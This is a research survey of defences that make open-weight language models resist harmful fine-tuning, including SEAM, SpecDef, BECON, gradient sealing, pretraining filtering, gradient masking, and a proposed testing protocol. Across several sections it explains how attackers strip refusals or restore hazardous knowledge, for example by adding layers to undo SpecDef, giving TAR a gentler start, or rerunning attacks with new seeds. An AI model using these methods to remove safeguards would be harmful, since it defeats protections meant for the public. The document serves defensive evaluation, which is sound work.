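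A likely reason is that the model practises against small disturbances, while an attacker can keep training until the activations have moved much further. Vaccine did little harm to performance on the customers' own tasks in those tests, lowering accuracy by at most about three points. The developer can decide which refusals to practise, so the method could in principle favour a few of them, but it would first need to protect them much better.

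### Models that lose ability when misused

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) traces the idea of a self-destructing model to Henderson and colleagues, who in 2023 looked for weights from which harmless fine-tuning works but harmful fine-tuning gets stuck. Their aim, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), was to make models harder to adapt to harmful tasks. Despite the name, no part of such a model has to break. TAR builds on this approach.

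Wang and colleagues take the name literally. Their method, SEAM, tries to make harmful training damage everything else the model can do. It uses two gradients: one for learning harmful answers and one for doing better on ordinary tasks. Training pushes these to point in opposite directions. After a small step of harmful training,

change in ordinary loss ≈ −(step size) × (harmful gradient · ordinary gradient)

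Suppose the gradients of the ordinary loss and the loss on harmful answers are (3, 4) and (−4, −3), and the step size is 0.01. Their dot product is −24, so a step towards harmful answers raises the ordinary loss by about 0.24, making the model worse at its normal work. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and raises its starting loss on harmful answers, so an attacker must take more of these damaging steps.

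The researchers report that SEAM models stay mostly harmless after weak attacks and collapse after strong ones, and that they keep their abilities and remain trainable if nobody misuses them. Related methods cause the collapse differently. CTRAP, for example, trains the model to repeat one fixed token after a simulated harmful fine-tuning step.

If the gradients are opposed, a step of ordinary training should also raise the loss on harmful answers, so honest customers might strengthen the protection without knowing it. But this holds only near the released weights, because the gradients change as training goes on. An attacker could presumably also mix ordinary data into the harmful set to repair some of the damage to the model's ordinary performance.

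A defence triggered only by further training does nothing against an attacker who doesn't train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or activations instead, which takes far fewer resources. The models it tests include one with a self-destructive defence.

SEAM's trap could in principle protect only some refusals, because the developer chooses the harmful examples. But the published version used a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. Even a trap built only from questions about nerve agents might go off when a novelist tried to remove the refusal to write insults, since the gradients for removing the two refusals may be similar. The work on refusal directions suggests that they often would be. A collapsed model would hurt the customer far more than slow training would.

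### Stretching the weights

In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed a lock that makes further training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. They compare it with digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music, which is backed by laws against circumventing it.

The lock works because a training step of normal size overshoots when the loss curves very sharply in one direction, which makes the model worse. The attacker has to take smaller steps, and eventually the steps are too small to change the other weights noticeably.

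A developer can create that curvature without changing what the model does. For example, if a single weight of 2 gives output = 2 × input, the developer can replace it with two weights in a row, 20,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 2. But if a training step then adds 0.0001 to the second weight, the output doubles.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecDef, a method that does this to whole matrices. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into pieces and gives each piece a singular value, a number that measures its strength. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor, then inserts an extra layer that divides the factor back out. Altering 10 layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. Scores on general tests changed by no more than about one percentage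 point, even with a multiplier of a billion. The extra layers make the model bigger, and one small model more than doubled in size when SpecDef altered all its layers.

### What the theorems say

The mathematical case begins with a standard result for the best possible method that uses only gradients. Let L be the sharpest curvature of the loss, d the distance to the weights the attacker wants, and ε the remaining error the attacker will accept. The number of steps is then about

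√(2 × L × d² ÷ ε)

so a million times more curvature means about a thousand times more steps. This assumes a smooth loss that is bowl-shaped around the starting point. The researchers give a slower rate for losses without that shape.

Rosati and colleagues then prove that increasing a singular value of a weight matrix raises a lower bound on the curvature. The bound also depends on how well that matrix lines up with its neighbours, and if they line up badly, the developer may need to alter more layers. They also prove that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, assuming that inputs are bounded and activation functions don't amplify their inputs much.

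The step count is a weaker guarantee than it looks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* criticizes a similar argument because such formulas show how many steps are enough, while training may need fewer. In SpecDef's own tests on the 20-billion-parameter model, an attacker using LoRA took 580 steps to reach the target score of 60%. With a multiplier of 1,000, the average fell to 16 steps, although at least one run also damaged the model's general predictions. A weak lock can therefore speed up the attacker, because larger gradients help until they become unstable.

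At a multiplier of 10,000, every run on that model broke down within about 10 steps. Rosati and colleagues count a breakdown as a success for the defence. The same multiplier stopped every attempt to restore hazardous biology knowledge to an 8-billion-parameter model at five learning rates, while the ten earlier defences tested, including TAR and RepNoise, each failed at one or more learning rates. Three more-sophisticated optimizers also failed to overcome SpecDef at high multipliers.

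An attacker who knows about the lock can undo it by adding layers, and the last theorem gives an upper bound on how many are needed. If the largest singular value in a model with n layers is M, adding at most (k − 1) × n layers can reduce it to the k-th root of M. With k = 3, a stretch of 1,000,000 becomes three stretches of 100. Even if the developer increases the multiplier enormously, the number of layers the attacker has to add grows only slowly.

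The researchers confirmed this on a model with 360 million parameters. Without the lock, its refusals fell within 10 training steps. To undo a multiplier of 100,000 in every layer, the attacker had to make the locked model about four times larger, and a multiplier of 10 million required making it about ten times larger. In that case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might deter someone already short of hardware, but the added cost is small for an attack that began at a few dollars.

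Rosati and colleagues conclude that no method based only on slowing training can secure a model against a capable attacker. The result doesn't cover other kinds of defence, such as hardware that checks what software is running. Even if a defence blocked all fine-tuning, an attacker could still train a fresh model to imitate the protected one, as *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* notes.

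The lock also can't form a protected tier. It blocks all training equally, so the resistance ratio stays at 1. It could still suit a developer who wants people to be able to run a model but not retrain it. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might make the lock selective by tying particular singular values to particular kinds of data.

### Slowing only the harmful training

Condition-number methods aim to slow fine-tuning selectively. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* brings them to language models with BECON, which reshapes the loss only on harmful data.

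BECON has two parts. The first creates a plateau by simulating one small step of harmful training and penalising the model if the harmful loss falls. The second makes the curvature more uneven. It splits harmful examples into small batches, compares their gradients, and makes the largest gradient larger and the smallest smaller. This takes little compute because it avoids calculating the curvature directly. On a fine-tuning service where a fifth of the customer's maths data was harmful, the plateau part alone reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 10.4%, the curvature part alone reduced them to 20.1%, and both together reduced them to 3.7%. Maths accuracy after training was 15.4% with BECON and 10.9% without it.

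BECON was much weaker against attackers who had the weights. When trained only on harmful data, the model gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time after 5 passes through the data, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. With a learning rate five times higher, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.0% to 34.3%, so an attacker can cross the plateau by taking larger steps. The paper acknowledges that BECON slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it.

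BECON was better at keeping suppressed knowledge from returning. After a standard method had suppressed a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of hazardous biology, fine-tuning on 60 examples brought accuracy back up to 63%. With BECON added, the same fine-tuning raised it only to 36%.

BECON's side effects were moderate and varied by task. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on a set of easy science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, while MMLU barely changed. The model could still be trained to sort news articles and film reviews, but maths training reached 16.0% instead of 18.2%. Because harmless training remains possible, BECON comes closer than SpecDef to creating a tier of commitments that are harder to change. The experiments treated harmful data as a single category, so they didn't test whether BECON can separate one refusal from another.

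### Blocking a capability in advance

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes blocking a capability that the model may not have yet. The developer names a forbidden subject and tries to prevent later training from teaching it to the model.

The method uses the gates in a model's feed-forward layers. Each gate applies a function called SiLU to its input u. The slope of SiLU is 0.5 at u = 0 and close to zero when u is very negative. During training, the gate multiplies the training signals passing through it by this slope. At u = −4 the size of the slope is about 0.05, so the gate passes on roughly a tenth of the signal it would at u = 0.

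First, the developer briefly trains a throwaway copy on examples of the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise. These are the gates that learning seems to use. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains them with an extra penalty on the chosen gates:

penalty = (u − τ)² if u is above the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise

With τ = −4, the penalty is 9 for an input of −1 and 0 for an input of −5. Other terms in the loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

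The researchers tested this on invented authors, using models that had never seen the facts about them. The defender and the attacker had different questions about the same 20 people. The score below is the average share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicted correctly after five passes of the attacker's training:

| Model | No protection | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|
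| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 90.9% | 92.9% |

These gains are small, and there was none in the largest model. Another measure is the attacker's best result at any point where the model still has 90% of its general usefulness. It fell from 50.1% to 27.9% in the smallest Llama model but rose from 53.7% to 86.2% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The increase is a serious problem for the method, since a real attacker would keep the best version.

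Li and colleagues also suppressed a model's knowledge of hazardous biology and tried to stop the model from relearning it. After a 125-step attack, the sealed model scored 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the original. But a model trained with RMU, which has no sealing, scored 34.8% in the same test, even though RMU had failed against TAR's attacks. This attack was probably too weak to show how much sealing adds.

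Measurements of the gates suggest that the effect is limited because the penalty pushed them only slightly towards closing, and further training partly reopened them. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chosen gates were below the threshold only 3.3% of the time at release and 0.6% after the attack.

Of these proposals, gradient sealing nevertheless has the tests most relevant to making some commitments harder to change than others. It targets one subject, and the researchers checked whether the model could still learn another. After training on economics, three sealed models ended with almost the same loss as unprotected ones. One of them then went through the attack on the invented authors and still scored lower than an unprotected model with the same economics training (5.1% against 6.5%). For the main comparisons, the researchers adjusted every defended model to keep at least 95%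 of its original usefulness at release.

The method is better suited to limiting what a model knows than to preserving a refusal, because blocking the routes by which the model could learn more doesn't remove what it already knows. Developers also have to guess which routes an attacker's training will use, whereas filtering the pretraining data doesn't require that prediction.

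## Building a limit in during pretraining

Most of the defences so far start from a finished model, which already has the knowledge an attacker wants. During pretraining, a developer can keep the model from acquiring that knowledge by leaving the hazardous text out of the data. Alternatively, the developer can leave the text in, confine what the model learns from it to a known set of weights, and delete those weights before release.

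### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models from scratch, filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, which developers call annealing or mid-training, covered the last 50 billion tokens and used more instructional and specialist text.

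The filter works in two stages:

1. A keyword search checks every document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set, and more than 90% of them did.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and rejects those it rates as likely to be hazardous.

The strong setting skipped the classifier and rejected every document the keywords flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the annealing stage. A weaker setting did the same in the main stage but added the classifier for annealing, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

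The main test was the biology part of WMDP. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of those questions right without knowing any biology, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. These models had no refusal training, so refusals can't explain the low scores. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology.

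### What it takes to teach the material back

The researchers then ran four fine-tuning attacks on the models, using 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. Two attacks changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted the attacks for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models with defences added in post-training.

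Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same amount of harmless Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of biological threats either. But circuit breakers, which suppress knowledge in a model that has already been trained, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

Each ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the data to be the bigger obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets cost more than $200,000, and they think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help to assemble something similar.

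If that is right, a limit that costs $25,000 to undo would have a resistance ratio of 10,000, since Volkov removed the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for $2.50. However, the two figures come from different models.

An attacker might find the data more cheaply, though, because the filter ran on public web text. They could run a similar keyword search on the same text and collect roughly the same documents the developer removed. If those documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main stage, nearly 140 times as many as the attack used. Training on all of them would cost about $14,000 at the same assumed price, and an attacker who picked out the most relevant documents would pay less. That is still thousands of times the cost of removing a refusal, but many small companies could afford it.

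Filtering also nearly meets the other requirement for a protected tier, that everything else stays easy to change. Leaving out documents about viruses doesn't make the model's refusal to write insults harder to change. It presumably doesn't make the model harder to train on law or fiction either, although a customer who wants a medical assistant may have to teach it more.

The main doubt is whether the result holds for much more capable models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered version got half the WMDP biology questions right, and the models were weaker than other open models of similar size. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it learned. The researchers also note that a better attack than theirs could well exist.

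### Information that arrives in the prompt

Filtering pretraining data limits what a model learns, but users can still give it information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. If the model finds a fact with an ordinary web search, the user could have found it too, so the model has added little. The risk is greater when the user has a stack of technical papers and needs help understanding them.

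Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology texts and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breakers. Someone with an open-weight model and the relevant papers can take both steps.

A filtered model can still use facts it is given, which could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material, while everyone else uses the same model without the database.

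### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used filtering to limit hacking ability in a model about 400 times larger. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, and anyone can download the weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding, because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

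Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot removed security-related data fairly late, during mid-training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro in an announcement on its Kimi website as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so it probably retained anything K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, also filtered the main pretraining stage.

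Moonshot measured the effect by training a second version without the removal. Its test gives a model the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and counts how often the model turns the flaw into a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of K3 and of a rival open model:

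| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3 without it, and the removal prevented only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The removal was a modest success by Moonshot's own standard, which was to avoid pushing the frontier, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and would otherwise have scored above it. It is a very weak limit on what the model can do, since the model still solves four tasks in five without an attacker doing anything to undo the removal.

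Filtering probably worked much better for biology because the WMDP questions test specific facts, and a model can't easily guess facts about a virus that was absent from its training data. Breaking into software depends more on reading code closely, planning and persisting, which a model learns from any hard programming task. Maier writes that hacking ability rose steadily with the amount of post-training, although nobody set out to teach it. A developer could remove more of that ability only by giving up some of the coding ability that customers pay for.

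Moonshot's scores also measure the model before anyone tampers with it, so they don't show how well the limit resists tampering. Restoring the missing 9.5 points may take little effort, because the model already has most of the skill and an attacker can check automatically whether an exploit works.

These narrow filters are not yet routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a pretraining filter for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future models. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several other leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had explained in detail what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

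### Whether the same approach works for values

Filtering out bad behaviour turns out to be very different from filtering out facts. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web documents for how unsafe they were, and pretrained models on different selections. They then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
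|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of unsafe documents | 33.6% |

Maini and colleagues found that training a model on only the safest documents made it less safe. Adding rewritten unsafe documents and refusals based on the most unsafe material improved safety, and adding texts that teach moral reasoning improved it most. They concluded that a model needs some exposure to harmful content to resist it.

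That conclusion seems to clash with the biology result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it applies only to propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents can keep the model from learning them. This is speculation, but it fits the evidence well and may also explain the Kimi result. Hacking falls between the two because it combines a few specialised facts with a skill that the model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

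Developers can't build in a value such as honesty by removing documents from the pretraining data, because no small set of documents teaches a model to deceive. They have to add text that supports the value.

The elasticity argument predicts that this should work, because a model that reverts toward its pretraining data would keep a commitment that agrees with that data. The evidence so far is mixed. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses the framework of Maini and colleagues and finds that safety pretraining largely preserves a model's safety through later fine-tuning, though the model is less useful than one with ordinary safety post-training. But when O'Brien and colleagues used fine-tuning to attack some of the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, those models were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered ones. They were also vulnerable to prompts containing a series of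 worked examples. Adding supportive text may therefore protect values against accidental damage, but it is not a reliable defense against an attacker.

It is also hard to write documents that reliably teach a model what the developer intends. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding false information about biological threats to the annealing stage. They had a language model rewrite scientific documents in two ways, either adding errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice or changing the content drastically. Models trained on these documents were perhaps slightly slower to relearn the real facts, but they often scored higher on the biology tests than models with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess, and that thousands of separately written falsehoods didn't form a coherent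 belief. Documents about honesty might similarly teach a model a lot about honesty without making it more honest.

Cost is another obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining data as a powerful way to shape both what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but warns that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Comparing two versions of a document collection requires pretraining two models. The best time to add the material is also a research question, which *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studies.

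*Can Native Safety Travel?* proposes to avoid the expense by pretraining one small model for safety and using it to teach larger ones. It would use on-policy distillation, in which the larger model writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them token by token. Beam's developer already uses this kind of method to merge a dedicated safety teacher into its main model, although that teacher acquired its safety in post-training. In the proposal, the larger model would learn safety only after pretraining on ordinary text. It might copy the teacher's answers without the durability that pretraining gave them, so it needs its own test of whether its safety survives fine-tuning.

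None of this yet makes a chosen set of values harder to change than the rest. Texts about moral reasoning promote a whole outlook and would probably strengthen many commitments together. To protect one commitment more than others, such as accepting human correction, a developer would have to add documents about it specifically and then check that it withstands the same training better than the others do.

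### Gradient routing

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text. Useful documents often contain a few hazardous paragraphs. A filter that catches nearly all the hazardous text also rejects a lot of harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

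Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed keeping the text and controlling where the model stores what it learns. To find the gradients, a training program runs a document forwards through the model and then works backwards. Gradient routing leaves the forward run unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a mask on its way back, and the mask depends on the document:

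gradient at unit v = sum over every unit u that v feeds of (mask from v to u) × (gradient at u) × (effect of v on u)

If every mask is 1, this is ordinary training. A mask of 0 stops the gradient at that connection, so the document doesn't update the weights behind it through that route.

Suppose a model has an ordinary weight of 2.0 and a reserved weight of 1.0, and the step size is 0.5. A document about viruses produces a gradient of 0.4 for the ordinary weight and 0.6 for the reserved weight. Training multiplies these gradients by masks of 0 and 1, so the ordinary weight stays at 2.0 and the reserved weight moves to 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. When the developer later sets the reserved weight to zero, the model loses everything it learned from this document.

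Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for any digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by itself, since an ordinary network trained on only one group of digits learns a code that also works well for the other.

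For language models, they used a procedure with three steps:

1. Expand the model by adding new neurons to certain layers.
2. Train it from scratch, routing selected tokens in the unwanted text to the new neurons.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on ordinary text to repair any damage.

They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as unwanted. When they labelled only some of those stories, the procedure worked better than every alternative they tried, including filtering out the labelled stories. They also applied it to a 700-million-parameter model.

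Routing can work better than filtering because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, the model tends to use that part for related text, and training on that text tends to update it too. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single entry in the residual stream, and that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. The model learns freely from any document that a filter misses, but with routing, much of what it learns from such a document may still end up in the weights that the developer will delete.

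### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, refined the method into selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer, and treat three kinds of text differently:

| Text | While the model runs | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
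| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights |

The step in the middle row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them does less damage. The other main change is to mask the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. The gradient can still pass back through the network undisturbed, and less of the unwanted material leaks into the ordinary weights.

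To measure leakage, the researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed their ability in Spanish. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, they left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. Larger models leaked less across the range tested, from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the largest is more than 40,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

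The more realistic experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. They compared the result with two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Then they fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

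| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The limits built in during pretraining lasted about seven times as long as the one added afterwards. Masking was no harder to undo than strict filtering, but it left the model with more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It took about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. A slightly worse model may relearn more slowly, which could account for part of the result. The last stretch of the masked model's relearning looked much the same as that of weakly filtered models that the researchers had stopped early, at the same general level.

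The token counts suggest that limits of this kind can be made only so hard to remove. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning it took 92 million, roughly two-thirds as many. Once a model is ignorant of a subject, an attacker needs about as much training to restore the knowledge as it would take to teach the subject to any model, and no method of deletion can raise that amount much. Developers can expect strong protection for large, specialised bodies of knowledge and very little for a secret that fits on one page.

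Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer questions about real hazards. They expect that, as with filtering, a user could supply the missing facts in the prompt.

Unlike filtering, masking produces two models from a single training run, a complete one and, after the deletion, a limited one. A developer could release the limited version and keep the complete one for vetted medical researchers. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a developer who decides the limit was too broad still has the complete version. A filtered model would have to be trained on the missing material later, which some research suggests works less well than including it in pretraining.

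### Routing a commitment

Gradient routing protects a limit by deleting part of the model, but a refusal has to stay in the model. The most obvious way to use gradient routing for a refusal would be to put the refusal in a known location. A developer could route examples of refusing to help with nerve agents into reserved weights, and would then not need the unreliable searches that researchers use to locate refusals in finished models.

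Confining the limit to reserved weights would probably backfire in an open-weights model, because an attacker could look for those weights and delete them. A fine-tuning service would benefit more, since it could freeze the reserved weights or restore them after each customer's training. Wei and colleagues' attempt to freeze Llama 2's refusals may have been undermined because they had not identified all the weights involved. Routing the limit into known weights would solve that problem, but fine-tuning could still train the other weights to bypass the frozen ones.

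Absorption helps when a developer wants to catch every document about a subject, but it could also cause trouble here because a tier needs a sharp boundary. If routing "California" also pulls in Oregon, then routing refusals about nerve agents might pull in refusals to write insults, and freezing the region would make both harder to change.

Developers could also confine an unwanted behaviour to one part of the model and then delete that part. Cloud and colleagues did something similar in a simple game, where an agent learned to walk to two kinds of square. They confined each habit to its own module, then removed one module to steer the agent towards the other kind of square. This worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels. A developer might likewise route examples of helping with nerve agents into reserved weights and delete those weights before release.

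The likely problem is that a habit takes little training to relearn. Restoring the Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, but in the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, 100 harmful examples were enough to make Llama 2 almost entirely stop refusing. A model that has lost only the habit of helping with nerve agents still has the knowledge of chemistry and still helps with everything else, so an attacker would have very little to teach it.

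## Testing whether a protected tier holds

Most of the evidence that a defence works comes from the people who built it, who also chose which attacks to try. Outside testers have usually found much less protection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that papers on new defences often report that a model withstood training on thousands of harmful examples. The best result these researchers know of from independent testing is a model that withstood several hundred training steps.

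A protected tier takes more testing than an ordinary safeguard, because the developer is claiming that one commitment is harder to break than another. The tester has to find out how hard each is to break in the same model.

### A test in order

1. Name the commitment, the attacker's access and the point at which the commitment counts as broken. For example, the model refuses to help make nerve agents, the attacker has the weights, and the refusal is broken once the model complies with more than half of the test requests.
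2. Choose how much general ability the model may lose, such as 10% of its score on a broad exam.
3. Search for the cheapest training that breaks the commitment within that limit. Vary the data, the training settings and the random choices, and include attacks by people who know how the defence works.
4. Try routes that need no training, such as unusual prompts and direct edits to the activations or weights.
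5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for an ordinary commitment, such as the refusal to write insults, with the same access and limits. Divide the protected figure by the ordinary one to get the resistance ratio.
6. Test both commitments in a copy of the model without the defence.

The tester should settle the first two steps before seeing any results, because a developer who picks the thresholds afterwards can often find some that make the defence look good. The third step should include training aimed at other commitments. If a novelist trains a model to stop refusing to write insults, and it also stops refusing to help with nerve agents, then training on insults is an attack on the protected refusal that takes little effort and that testers can easily overlook.

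Training steps are a poor unit once the fourth step is included, because an attack with no training takes zero of them. If that attack breaks both commitments, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Measuring attacks in money or working time avoids this problem.

A claim about durability can be limited to a specified attack, as security ratings for safes are. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a refusal withstands an expert with the model's weights, standard training software and $1,000 of computing, and others could test that claim.

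Few developers publish anything like this. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with a published fine-tuning attack carried out before its release. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this standard as a moving target. Each release raises the level of danger among existing models, which makes the standard easier for the next one to meet.

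### Small changes that reversed the results

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, and RepNoise, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. They attacked the models that the original researchers had released, mostly with kinds of attack that those researchers said the defences could withstand. For TAR, they tested the restriction on biosecurity knowledge, where guessing gives a score of 25%.

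| Change to the test | Defence | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs of each attack, with the data in random order | TAR | Two attacks failed and a third reached about 45% | All three exceeded 60% in their best run |
| Five runs of each attack, with the data in random order | RepNoise | The model stayed mostly safe | At two of three learning rates, the best attack did about as much damage as on the undefended model |
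| A gentler start to the training | TAR | The attack failed | The attack succeeded consistently |
| A different prompt format, with answers in free text | TAR, first version | About 25% without any attack | Over 45% without any attack |

The original software presented the training examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack could only give the same result. The published figures fell within the range of the five new runs, so the original researchers had reported a real outcome. However, an attacker can keep trying until a run gives a better one.

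Suppose an attack works one time in three. A tester who runs it once has a 67% chance of seeing it fail. After five runs, the chance of seeing only failures is still (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. A defence that stops two attempts out of three only raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from one to three.

The first few training steps on a TAR model produce enormous gradients, which seem to throw the weights so far off that the model stops working. The gentler start worked because its smaller first steps mostly avoid this. The new attack took about as much computing as the old one. An attacker could find this weakness without knowing much about TAR, since large early gradients show up in any ordinary training log.

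Qi and colleagues also trained the defended models on harmless data. A hundred examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered most of its hazardous biology knowledge after training on text that the defence was not supposed to affect. Neither dataset contained the missing material, so the models must still have had it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed a similar test with Wikipedia text. Training on harmless data is therefore a good way to check whether a developer has removed knowledge or only hidden it.

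A second version of TAR fixed the problem with the prompt format, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Testing it only on MMLU would have missed most of the damage, because it scored 55.0 there, compared with 65.7 for the undefended model, but only 4.8 on school maths problems, compared with 74.4.

The defence also weakened the model's refusals. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test set and from 22.2% to 32.2% on another. This side effect could make a tier look better than it is. Suppose that removing either of two commitments takes 100 steps, and a defence leaves the protected one at 100 but lowers the ordinary one to 25. The resistance ratio rises from 1 to 4, although neither commitment has become harder to change. Comparison with the undefended copy in step 6 would reveal this.

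### Searching for the worst case

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated much of the search. It tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two on harmless data, and one altered the model's activations as it ran. For each model and attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings.

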